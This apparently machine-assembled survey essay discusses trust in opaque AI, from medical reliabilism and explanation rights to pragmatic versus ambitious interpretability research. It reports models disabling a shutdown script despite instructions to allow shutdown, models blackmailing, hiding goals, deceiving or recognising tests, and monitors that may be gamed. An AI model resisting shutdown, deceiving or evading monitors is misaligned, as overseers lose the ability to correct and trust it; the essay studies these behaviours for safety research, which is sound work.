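London's argument depends on the state of medical knowledge. Computational reliabilism is a more general theory of when people may trust the results of a computation that nobody can follow. Durán and Formanek proposed it for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). They adapted it from process reliabilism, the epistemological theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, people can trust their eyesight in good light without knowing how the retina works.

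Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI. They imagine a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. Medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, which means that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The formal version compares a reliable process with one that has only been lucky:

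P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results were luck).

To apply this, people need some way of telling a reliable system from a lucky one. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators from the original theory:

- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification.
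- **A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.** People look at how well established methods of designing, coding and running such systems have worked.
- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists in the field assess the system and its results.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning across the sciences. He calls the theory externalist because an algorithm's reliability justifies its output, without anyone having to show how the algorithm works inside.

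In this theory, a reliable system needs more than a high accuracy score. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from pictures of their faces. The system might score well on accuracy, but it would not count as reliable, because expert knowledge suggests that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. Experts can easily reject this system because the face is its only input. A chest X-ray, however, may show both signs of disease and marks that identify the hospital, so experts cannot say whether a system relies on the right features until somebody finds out which ones it uses. In such cases, the expert-knowledge indicator may require some of the transparency that the theory was meant to do without.

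Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot solve the problem of opacity. To make an opaque algorithm A transparent, people usually build a second algorithm P, which might produce a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced A. But the user needs a reason to believe that P describes A correctly. P may leave out variables that A uses, and may be just as hard to follow. Explaining P with a third algorithm would raise the same question.

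This is a good argument against taking a heat map at face value, but it is less effective against explanations that researchers have tested. If P identifies a feature as important, researchers can remove the feature and see whether A's output changes as P predicts. A reliabilist who trusts a dose because the system has passed enough tests should be willing to trust an explanation on the same grounds. Durán and Jongsma suggest adding transparency as another indicator of reliability, but they are inconsistent about its importance. They say that the theory does not require transparency and later call it necessary but not sufficient.

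In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) thinks the four indicators of computational reliabilism cover the right subjects but are too vague to use. The theory doesn't say which tests a medical system must pass or how accurate it must be. Grote also finds the formal definition weak, because a system could count as reliable for being slightly better than a very poor predecessor. He considers computational reliabilism a promising research programme rather than a complete theory.

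Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability can justify believing an algorithm's result, but that acting on it takes further deliberation about risks and values. In their example, an algorithm predicts whether a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection. If the predicted risk is raised, some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and believe that they were putting safety first.

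### What people want interpretability for

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that the demand for interpretability is poorly defined and often irrelevant. *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's 2021 summary of her paper, explains that people may want to understand a prediction, the process that caused it, or the reasons that justify it. An account of the causal process need not supply those reasons, just as telling someone which neurons fired when a person gave an answer would not tell them why she gave it in the sense they meant.

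Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability for some other purpose, and that they overlook other solutions when they treat it as the goal. Buijsman describes three of the purposes Krishnan considers. One is to justify believing an output, for which Krishnan thinks reliability is enough. Another is to prevent discrimination, which people can detect by comparing outcomes across groups and reduce with methods that work on opaque models. A third is to reconcile an output with a conflicting human judgement, for which Krishnan suggests it is enough to know which features the system used.

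Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), who favour transparency, support her answer on discrimination. They agree in *Critical Engagement* that people can test a model's reliability and fairness by comparing a large set of its outputs with existing data. Her answer about conflicting judgements looks weaker, because Buijsman cites several studies in which showing people the influential features did little to improve their decisions.

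Krishnan's approach is also useful outside medicine, because it requires people to say what an explanation would let them do. Safety researchers want explanations partly to predict how a policy will behave in untested situations, and substitutes for explanation are harder to name for this purpose than for preventing discrimination. Krishnan says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

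### Human decisions are opaque too

It may seem unfair to reject a machine for reasoning that nobody can inspect if nobody can inspect a doctor's reasoning either. Zerilli and colleagues made this argument in 2019. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Zerilli's group points out that people are often wrong about their own motives and can invent reasons after the fact. London makes a similar point about clinicians, who often have to judge whether a trial's results apply to a patient unlike those who took part. They may be unable to say what information guided that judgement, and equally qualified colleagues might disagree with it. He adds that software is easier to test and improve than a clinician.

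Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that there is a good reason for the different standards. According to Grote's summary, they argue that technical systems malfunction because people made poor design choices, and that someone must be able to examine the technical details to correct the fault.

The reply is a strong argument for access to a system's design and training, but a weaker one for requiring a full account of its internal computation. In the pneumonia case, the detail that mattered was the choice to predict deaths under usual care, and investigators could examine that choice without understanding the network. In other cases, training may produce a faulty rule that cannot be traced to any single design decision. Investigators might then have to study the trained network, although they could also change the training data and see whether the fault disappears.

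Buijsman replies to the comparison with human decision-makers that people may explain their own decisions imperfectly, but others can still evaluate those explanations. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation out of habit and then defends it by citing the size of a tumour. Her explanation is wrong about her motive, but a colleague can still check the size and argue about whether it justifies operating. Hatherley and colleagues distinguish explanations of why someone reached a judgement from justifications of why it is a good one, and complain that research on explainable AI mostly neglects justifications. People often expect a justification from a doctor, and they can expect one from a hospital that uses an opaque system. The comparison gives them less reason to demand a mechanistic explanation, because no doctor can give one for her own brain.

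### Reliability outside the approved use

London's rule depends on someone deciding which uses a test covers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has part of this job for medical software. It classifies machine learning models as medical devices and evaluates them much as it does ultrasound or X-ray equipment. But conditions in a hospital may differ from those in the evaluation, even if the hospital uses the software for its approved purpose.

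Grote thinks the comparison between software and drugs fails here. Doctors often assume that a drug will have similar effects elsewhere if its trial included the relevant groups of patients, though philosophers of science dispute how safe this assumption is. But a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff use different cameras, label data differently or treat different patients. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images that the model could not grade.

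London could fairly cite this example in support of his position. People found the problem by using the model in real conditions, and studying the network would not have revealed the lighting in a particular hospital. The case shows that a hospital needs to test a system locally, which is close to what London recommends.

Testing alone is a weaker answer to Grote's other example. Researchers studied deep learning models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy, and found that many relied on features such as text on the image, its edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Trying the models at other hospitals might have revealed a fall in accuracy, but developers would still have had to find the cause before they could correct it. If the other hospitals marked their images in the same way, accuracy might not have fallen.

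Grote says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance in new places. Developers could in principle do without it by collecting enough varied data to cover almost every condition or by removing all the misleading features. In medicine, though, privacy rules limit how much data they can collect, and there are usually too many misleading features to remove. Explanations are therefore useful as a guide to what might go wrong, even when the final evidence has to come from a test.

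London's rule is most practical for a system with one task, a measurable outcome and someone to monitor the conditions of use. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because people use it for tasks its developers never listed. Regulators who applied the rule strictly would have to certify each task or forbid most of them. To treat success on some tasks as evidence about others, they would need a reason to think the model's reliability carries over. An explanation of how the model performs both sets of tasks might provide that reason, but so might a well-supported pattern in how its performance varies from task to task.

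### Accuracy and benefit to patients

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate system does not necessarily help patients. Doctors have to interpret its output, decide whether to follow it and discuss it with the patient. They may ignore an opaque system even when it is right, especially if they are experts or have seen it make a mistake. A less accurate system that doctors understand could therefore help patients more than a more accurate one they distrust. Hatherley and colleagues use London's phrase against him, suggesting that a preference for accurate black boxes may itself be a "lethal prejudice".

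Good advice can also fail to improve decisions outside medicine. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was 86% accurate, mainly because they kept their original answer in 72% of the cases where the system's answer differed from theirs.

People can also rely on a system too much. In another study that Buijsman cites, 181 professional recruiters each evaluated 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and made worse decisions overall than those with a 75% accurate one. Both results show that a system's accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring the decisions people make with it, though they don't show that explanations would have helped.

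This criticism does not defeat London's proposal because, as Grote acknowledges, London asks for trials that measure patient outcomes. But it does mean that the trials should test doctors and software together, and compare opaque systems with interpretable ones where both exist. Buijsman concedes that if the opaque system still leads to better results, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. London allows that a simpler model could be the right choice if its benefits outweigh its errors. Trials could therefore largely settle this part of the dispute for each use.

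People may also have to choose between accuracy and interpretability less often than London assumes. Rudin argues that simple models can often match neural networks when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised variables. She adds that people who can interpret a model's results can improve how they process the data, which may make the next version more accurate. She would allow a black box in a high-stakes decision only if nobody could build an interpretable model that performed as well. Buijsman reports that several empirical studies found no clear trade-off. However, Grote notes that recent advances in medical AI have come almost entirely from deep learning, and he doubts that very simple models are feasible for many clinical tasks. He prefers to add interpretable components to deep networks.

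Lim and colleagues also value transparency because doctors can learn from it. In their example, a doctor plans one treatment and a model recommends another. She sees that the model took the patient's ethnicity into account, investigates, and learns of a genetic risk she had overlooked. If she had deferred to an opaque model, this patient would have received the same treatment, but she would have learned nothing to help her with later patients. She also couldn't have spotted when the model used ethnicity wrongly. Lim and colleagues present this as one benefit to weigh against others, such as greater accuracy, and do not claim that transparency is necessary.

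### Whether people are owed reasons

Some objections would remain even if an opaque system produced the best possible outcomes. Buijsman compares the dispute to one about court trials. On one account, a procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Critics say defendants should also have a chance to present their case, even if the court could reach the right verdict without hearing them. Similarly, a bank or an employer may owe a reason to a person it turns down, however accurate its software is.

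Kate Vredenburgh defends such a claim in "The Right to Explanation" (2022). Buijsman reports that she bases it on informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to represent her own interests. People need to know the rules that govern a decision so they can plan how to meet them. Afterwards, they need to know how the decision was made so they can challenge mistakes or unfair treatment. Better accuracy would reduce mistakes, but it would not give people this kind of control over their lives.

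Holm applies a similar argument to medicine, where doctors and patients are supposed to make many decisions together. He uses an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts and lists the likely side effects. The doctor knows that the system is accurate but cannot explain why it recommended this treatment over the alternatives. Holm argues that the doctor therefore lacks information the patient needs to make an informed choice. He accepts that validation may be enough for medical decisions that do not require shared deliberation.

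Durán and Jongsma reply that a lack of choice, not opacity, threatens patients' autonomy. Developers could design the system to rank several treatments, and the doctor could explain the risks of each and ask what matters most to the patient. This would meet much of Holm's concern. It would not tell the patient why the system ranked one treatment first, but she probably wants to know why that treatment is likely to work better for someone like her. A complete account of the network's computations might not answer that question, because it is about her illness.

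European law already gives people some rights to an explanation. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on output from most of the kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's third annex. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right was to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which may delay the right's practical effect.

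In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related right under the General Data Protection Regulation in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the assessors actually applied to the customer's data. Saying how far different personal data would have led to a different result could be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not.

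An explanation of this last kind is causal but not mechanistic. A company can often produce one by changing an applicant's data and running the system again, without looking inside the network. A description of the network's circuits would probably be too technical to satisfy the court. Mechanistic research might still help an auditor check whether the company's explanation names the factors the system actually used.

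Vredenburgh's argument seems to call for more than one such comparison. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that she would have received a loan with a higher income, but not mention that her postcode also counted against her. To plan or complain effectively, she needs to know the main rules and how they apply to her. Buijsman adds that a person may accept all the facts behind a decision and still object to the reasoning. The applicant might ask why a gap in employment should count so heavily. The bank has to answer by justifying its policy, which a description of the network's computation cannot do.

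Buijsman considers proposals that organisations should instead publish a system's goals, how they turned those goals into technical specifications, and how well it performs. This information would help people object to the system as a whole, but not challenge the reasoning behind a single decision. He would keep opaque systems out of roles where their output largely determines the decision and a human only checks it. They could still support a human decision-maker who can explain her decision without referring to the AI. The person affected would then have reasons they could dispute, even though the network remained unexplained. But the decision-maker would have to do enough of the work to have her own reasons, which may lose some of the benefit of using a system that is more accurate than she is.

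## The case for using a model's internals without a full explanation

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that over the previous year it had given up trying to explain whole networks and turned to specific safety problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team measures success by progress on proxy tasks, which use current models to stand in for problems with future ones. The team recommends solving these tasks with the simplest method that works. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on this agenda.

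### Why the team gave up on full reverse engineering

The team used to aim at reverse engineering, or working out a trained network's algorithms as completely as possible. Kramár, a team member, co-wrote several posts on this work. One series covered, among other questions, whether a model's early layers specialise in local processing. Later posts presented better versions of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) as a few active features, which people then try to name. A further post reported negative results and the team's decision to give this research lower priority.

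Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, says he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to make sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations more accurately. The error fell, but nobody could say how low it had to go before the technique became useful. The team learned more once it asked what people could do with the autoencoders. They were useful for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler tools did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

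Other obstacles seemed likely to last. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, some of them spread across several layers. It is hard to learn what a component does by disabling it, because other components can compensate, an effect called self-repair. Recent models also reason in long chains and call other software, with some randomness at each step, so an explanation of how the network picks one word covers very little of what the system does.

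The team thinks networks contain some readable structure, which accounts for the main factors in their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. Researchers have made progress on the readable structure but very little on the heuristics. The team is willing to leave the heuristics unexplained, or to look for ways of limiting their effects. It therefore largely concedes the point Hendrycks and Hiscott make about unusual cases, so a pragmatic researcher will probably understand a model's rare behaviour least well.

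By 2025, models sometimes deceived users, exploited flaws in their training rewards or recognised that they were being tested, so researchers could study these behaviours directly instead of speculating about them. In Wiblin's summary, Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. In its own, milder statement, the team calls reverse engineering one bet among several and says that an additional researcher would probably do more good elsewhere.

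This advice depends on the team's goals and its view of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive. The team mainly wants AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, to go well, and it wants its research to pay off within about ten years. It thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it particularly values work that would be useful by then. Someone confident that AGI is far off has less reason to hurry, though the team thinks frequent checks against reality speed up research on any timescale.

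### From a goal to a proxy task

A focused project begins with an account of how the work could help AGI go well. Researchers use this to choose a North Star, the team's name for an intermediate goal that would matter if reached. They usually cannot test it directly because it concerns systems that do not exist yet, so they look for a proxy task on a current model. The team suggests checking that success on the task would change researchers' minds about progress towards the goal.

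One North Star is the ability to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems, which would help catch an AI that secretly works against its users. As a proxy task, one group can train a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers can try to discover it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an exercise like this. The team admires it but points out that the researchers could search a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious. Some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated document search, which might not work on a real hidden goal.

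Proxy tasks can also test understanding. If researchers claim that a single pattern of activity controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, they can predict that the model will comply without it, then remove the pattern and check. The team wants such tests to involve behaviour. It gives more weight to a finding that changing a pattern makes the model blackmail people more often than to a feature that seems to represent a concept because the texts that activate it look right, which it gives little weight.

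Other projects begin with curiosity. For these, the team recommends exploring a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, then checking after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, whether the findings help with any objective task. Researchers who have found nothing can extend the period once.

Venhoff and Arcuschin used this approach to study what a language model learns when developers train it to reason. They compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that the two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. The base model could continue quite well from "Wait" when given the word, which suggested that it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only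 to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. They learned something about the effect of the training without tracing a circuit for backtracking.

### The simplest method first

Once researchers have a task, the team tells them to try quick methods before building anything new. They can reword the prompt, or read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. They can also write the opening words of the answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. Two other quick methods use the model's internals. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. Steering adds a pattern to the activations, or subtracts one, to change what the model does. Anthropic's researchers used a steering pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts to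 make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested.

If these methods fail, researchers should find out why, improve them and compare the improved versions with the originals. The team accepts a complicated method if it does better in this comparison, but warns that every additional part is another place where a bug can go unnoticed, and that developers are unlikely to use a tool that is too complicated to run on a large model.

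The team's investigation of shutdown resistance shows the whole process. Its North Star was being able to tell whether behaviour that looks misaligned really is, or has a harmless explanation. For the proxy task, the team studied a model solving maths problems in a computer terminal. The model used a command to request each new problem, and was told that the computer would shut down after one of these requests, before the model had finished. It could prevent this by disabling a shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown.

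The team began by reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's chain of thought, because more elaborate tools were expensive to use on such a large model. The model seemed confused. It had been told both to finish the maths problems and to permit the shutdown, could not do both, and sometimes put the maths first. The team then stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence. Gemini complied every time, and the team concluded that the behaviour was benign.

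The chain of thought alone would have been weak evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability and its uses in safety, that a model's account of its own reasoning can be plausible without matching what the network computes. Changing the prompt was a better test because it altered only one factor. Even so, the result also fits a model that prefers to finish its work unless someone explicitly forbids it. This matters more for predicting what the model will do when nobody has ranked its instructions than for fixing the prompt. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer prompt. Nanda's team could not examine these models and could only guess that their specialisation in coding made the script attractive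 as a puzzle.

### What sets the approach apart

The shutdown investigation did not use the model's internals. The team accepts this, and says its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. The programme used to include only work that both examined a network's internals and tried to explain behaviour, but now includes work that does either. For example, reading a chain of thought can explain behaviour without examining internals, and a probe that flags misuse uses internals but explains very little.

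Casademunt and Juang used a model's internals to control what it learns during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. They wanted to handle cases where the training data contain a misleading cue that nobody can remove. To test this, they used data in which every example contained the cue, and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. After several methods failed, they found they could identify the part of the model's activations corresponding to the unwanted concept and remove it during training. This prevented some cases of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

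The training data had the same defect as the CoinRun levels, but Casademunt and Juang supplied the missing information through the network's internals rather than by changing the data. They didn't need a complete account of how the model used the concept, but their method has the same limitation as moving the coin, because someone has to recognise that the concept is unwanted.

People who seek mechanistic explanations judge them by how closely they match the model's computation. Nanda's team judges an explanation by what it lets people predict or change, and would judge reverse engineering the same way. The team will use a steering vector that works in tests without knowing exactly how it works, much as London accepts drugs on similar terms. But London asks for trials of the actual treatment on the outcomes that matter, while the team can only test its methods on stand-ins for systems that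 nobody has built. Much of the criticism concerns this difference.

### Whether practical goals discourage discovery

In the comments on the team's statement, a critic others call Richard objects to choosing research by its expected impact. He thinks this steers people away from important scientific work, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had thought of them, and they would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years.

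Richard contrasts engineering approaches to making models safer with scientific ones, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and show in advance that a solution will work. He accepts that engineering may reduce the risk, but thinks this would depend on luck. He also worries that pragmatic interpretability could drift into gathering evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Other commenters reply that most progress is incremental, and that many modest safety measures could together reduce the risk substantially. Part of this disagreement is about how hard AI safety is, which arguments about research style can't settle.

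Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, supports practical work but wants room for science alongside it. He told a workshop on mechanistic interpretability how Galileo used glass from the spectacle makers of Murano, near Venice, to improve the newly invented spyglass from threefold to twentyfold magnification. The Venetian senators saw its military value and doubled Galileo's salary. He then pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and discovered the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is, because people can take apart a second example of intelligence.

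A reader told Bau that this made Galileo sound idly curious, when Galileo had hoped to help resolve the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the text. The correction matters because the team demands both an objective test and a link to a North Star. Nanda says that the test shows whether a finding is true, while the link makes it more likely to be useful. Galileo's observations bore on whether the Earth was the centre of everything, so they could pass an objective test, but he could not have named a practical goal for them. The example is therefore a good argument against requiring a North Star for all research, but not against requiring a test. The team itself says that North Stars are less relevant to people whose aim is scientific understanding.

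Nanda's team also concedes that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries and that some of the field should pursue it. It thinks too many researchers will choose such work because they enjoy it, but finds this hard to judge. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic provides some evidence for the critics. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end but not for guiding the research. One of his projects began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and had no clear goal for a month or two before the researchers found a pattern of activity associated with the character. Nanda's team attributes the success of Lindsey's team to good judgement and early access to new models, and doubts that most researchers can rely on either.

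### Whether the metric displaces understanding

In the 2026 essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the programme combines the disadvantages of two better ones. Working with internals takes extra effort and resources, but researchers who do it have to compete with methods that need neither. Work continues if it improves the chosen metric, so understanding gradually stops counting as a separate achievement. Yogesh would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding the network or to improving the metric.

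Yogesh's example is a technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a description, and that the describing model may describe structure that isn't there. He concludes that the technique may fail both as an explanation and as a safety monitor, because it could invent the thoughts people use it to detect.

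The team partly answers this in its statement. Researchers who propose a method have to compare it with simpler ones, but those who offer an explanation mainly have to show that it makes correct and non-trivial predictions. The backtracking project, for example, did not need to beat every other way of comparing two models. But the team also says that most of interpretability's contributions to safety so far concern methods, because detailed facts about current models will seldom apply to future ones. Most of its work is therefore subject to the comparison Yogesh describes.

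If a tool loses that comparison, researchers have good reason to stop using it for that task. If a prompt detects deception as well as a probe does, building the probe added work without improving detection. Researchers have less reason to stop studying the mechanism, since the simpler method may fail later and they may then need to know why. A laboratory could avoid the trap by funding some projects for their predictions alone, but it would have to protect them from comparison with projects that produce immediate gains.

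### When a proxy stops being informative

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the team's programme, identifies the programme's main risk as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that catches a model only when it writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss strategic deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways to succeed at the task without achieving the goal, and to replace the task when it finds one.

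*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a deeper objection. Success on a proxy task supports a conclusion about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also produce success on the task but fail on the goal. In terms of the rule for updating odds in CoinRun, the evidence depends on this ratio:

P(success on the task | method will work on the goal) / P(success on the task | method exploits a quirk of the task).

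If both probabilities are close to 1, success provides almost no evidence about which hypothesis is true. A pragmatist can lower the second probability by testing the method on varied models and data, without first explaining the network. But choosing informative tests requires some idea of which quirks the method might be exploiting. Proxy tasks therefore still require causal reasoning, though not necessarily about the whole network.

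Researchers disagree about which proxies are most likely to remain informative. One commenter points out that supplying the opening words of a model's answer may reveal secrets only because current models do not recognise the technique. Researchers could test this by training a model to recognise it and checking whether it still works. The commenter expects artificial cases like this to be more informative about future systems than the ordinary behaviour of current ones. Someone replying in the thread accepts such cases as tests of a specific prediction but doubts that open-ended exploration of an artificial model would reveal much about real ones.

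Optimisation can also affect the model itself. *Features as Rewards* (2026), a project with links to the interpretability company Goodfire, uses features inside a model as a reward for training it on open-ended tasks, whose answers are hard to supervise directly. The network may contain information about the quality of an answer that would otherwise be hard to obtain. But training could change the feature without improving the behaviour, a danger also raised in reply to Gao's essay. Researchers can look for this during training by comparing the feature with an independent check on the answers. They need to keep that check out of the reward, or it may become unreliable in the same way.

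Using a signal only to monitor training carries less of this risk. Barez and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 that suggest such signals can be useful. In one, activations measured before fine-tuning predicted how well aligned the model would be afterwards. In the other, features associated with emergent misalignment sometimes revealed the problem before behavioural tests did. Developers would still put some selection pressure on these signals if they kept discarding models that triggered a warning and released the first that did not.

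### How pragmatic and ambitious research compare

Barez and colleagues divide interpretability research into six orientations, including studying how models develop during training and teaching models to explain themselves. They rate the pragmatic and ambitious orientations as follows:

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Immediate safety measures without complete understanding | Complete causal understanding, whatever it costs |
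| Measure of success | Performance on proxy tasks | Faithfulness, and whether the explanation can reproduce the behaviour |
| Main tools | Steering, probes and behavioural evaluation | Finding circuits and testing them with increasingly strict checks |
| Time to impact | Short | Long |
| Scalability | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception | Medium | High |

They recommend pragmatic work to people who need safety measures soon, and ambitious work to those who want a long-term guarantee that a model has no harmful behaviour. They expect some projects to combine the two. For example, developers can design networks that are easier to interpret, which is a practical change that serves the ambitious goal.

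These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and two need qualification. Pragmatic work is described as immediate, which is truer of many of its tools than of its purpose. Nanda's team distinguishes its programme from applied interpretability, where the goal is a present-day use such as monitoring for misuse. The team solves current tasks to learn which methods might work on future systems, and that benefit could take years to confirm.

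Ambitious work is rated highly for robustness to deception based on what a complete explanation would provide. Barez and colleagues themselves say that the work's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings and may not transfer to the most advanced models. Nobody can yet provide that level of robustness to someone who has to decide this year whether to deploy such a model. The rating is more useful for deciding what research to fund, since that robustness would be valuable if the research succeeded.

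## How a causal explanation is tested, and whether it is unique

Ambitious researchers judge an explanation by how faithfully it describes the network's computation. An unfaithful explanation can sound as convincing as a faithful one, so they need tests that an explanation could fail. Most of these tests assume a particular view of what a causal explanation is.

### Explanation and intervention

The philosopher James Woodward thinks a causal explanation should tell people how an outcome would change if something else changed. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, applies this interventionist account to learned systems. Suppose an outcome Y has the value y, and someone explains this by pointing out that X has the value x. Woodward's account sets three conditions:

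1. X and Y really have these values, and what the explanation says about how they are related is at least approximately true.
2. According to the explanation, Y takes the value y if someone intervenes to set X to x.
3. Someone could set X to a different value, and the explanation correctly describes the different value that Y would then take.

Watson imagines that a highly accurate system diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease, although he has no outward symptoms and the treatment is dangerous. The company that sells the system tells Jack's doctor only that it is very accurate. She could learn more by lowering the heart rate in a copy of Jack's record, leaving everything else the same, and running the system again. If the diagnosis disappears, Jack's heart rate helped to cause it. This would explain the system's output without showing that his heart rate has anything to do with the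 disease.

The intervention matters because two things can occur together without either causing the other. In another of Watson's examples, all the men in a group take a drug and none of the women do. If the people who took it recover more often, we cannot tell from the records whether the drug helped or men recover more easily. Assigning the drug at random would separate the drug's effect from the effect of sex. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced notation for this difference. P(Y | X = 1) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to be 1, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) is its probability when someone sets X to 1.

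### Three levels of causal evidence

Pearl also sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest, association, is about whether A and B occur together. The next, intervention, is about whether changing A changes B. The highest, counterfactual, is about whether changing A would have changed B in one particular case. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at a higher level. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), which raised the objection to proxy tasks, uses these levels to work out what each interpretability method can show.

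Their main example is a language model that refuses some requests. Let h be the activations at one layer, and let y record whether the model refuses. If a probe can predict refusal from h, then P(y | h) differs from P(y), so the layer carries information about refusal. But the layer may have no effect on refusal, because something earlier in the network could influence both. Researchers can test for an effect by replacing h with other values and checking whether P(y | do(h = new value)) differs from the usual refusal rate. If it does, the layer affects refusal on the prompts they tested. Other mechanisms may also affect refusal, and the result may not hold for new ways of tricking the model. A counterfactual question would be what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past its refusals.

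The common methods fit into this scheme as follows:

| Method | What researchers do | Level | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a classifier to read a property from activations | Association | The activations carry information about the property |
| Sparse autoencoder | Rewrite activations as a few active features | Association | The features can reconstruct the activations |
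| Ablation | Switch a component off or hold it at a fixed value | Intervention | The component affects behaviour on the tested prompts |
| Activation patching | Copy a component's activations from one run into another | Intervention | Changing this component is enough to shift the output |
| Steering | Add a pattern to the activations | Intervention | The pattern gives people some control over behaviour |

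Researchers often want to conclude more than this. Adding a pattern may make a model more honest even if the pattern is not how the model represents honesty, because the pattern may combine several concepts or work by a route the model does not normally use. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, some papers describe "the circuit" for a behaviour based on patching, which cannot rule out other circuits. Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

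They also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic about claims that concern only activations. An engineer can rerun a network on the same prompt, repeat every random choice and change one activation, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The difficult part is translating between activations and concepts. To say that the model would have refused if it had recognised the danger, the engineer needs to know which activations amount to recognising danger and which others to leave alone.

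### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes that translation precise. Atticus Geiger and his colleagues developed it for neural networks in a series of papers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces it with the example of a network that adds three whole numbers. An explanation consists of a simple algorithm and a mapping that assigns each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network. It is correct if changing one of those parts always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

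Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. They then rerun the base input, replacing the activations in one part of the network with those from the source run. They do the same with the corresponding variable in the algorithm and compare the network's answer with the algorithm's.

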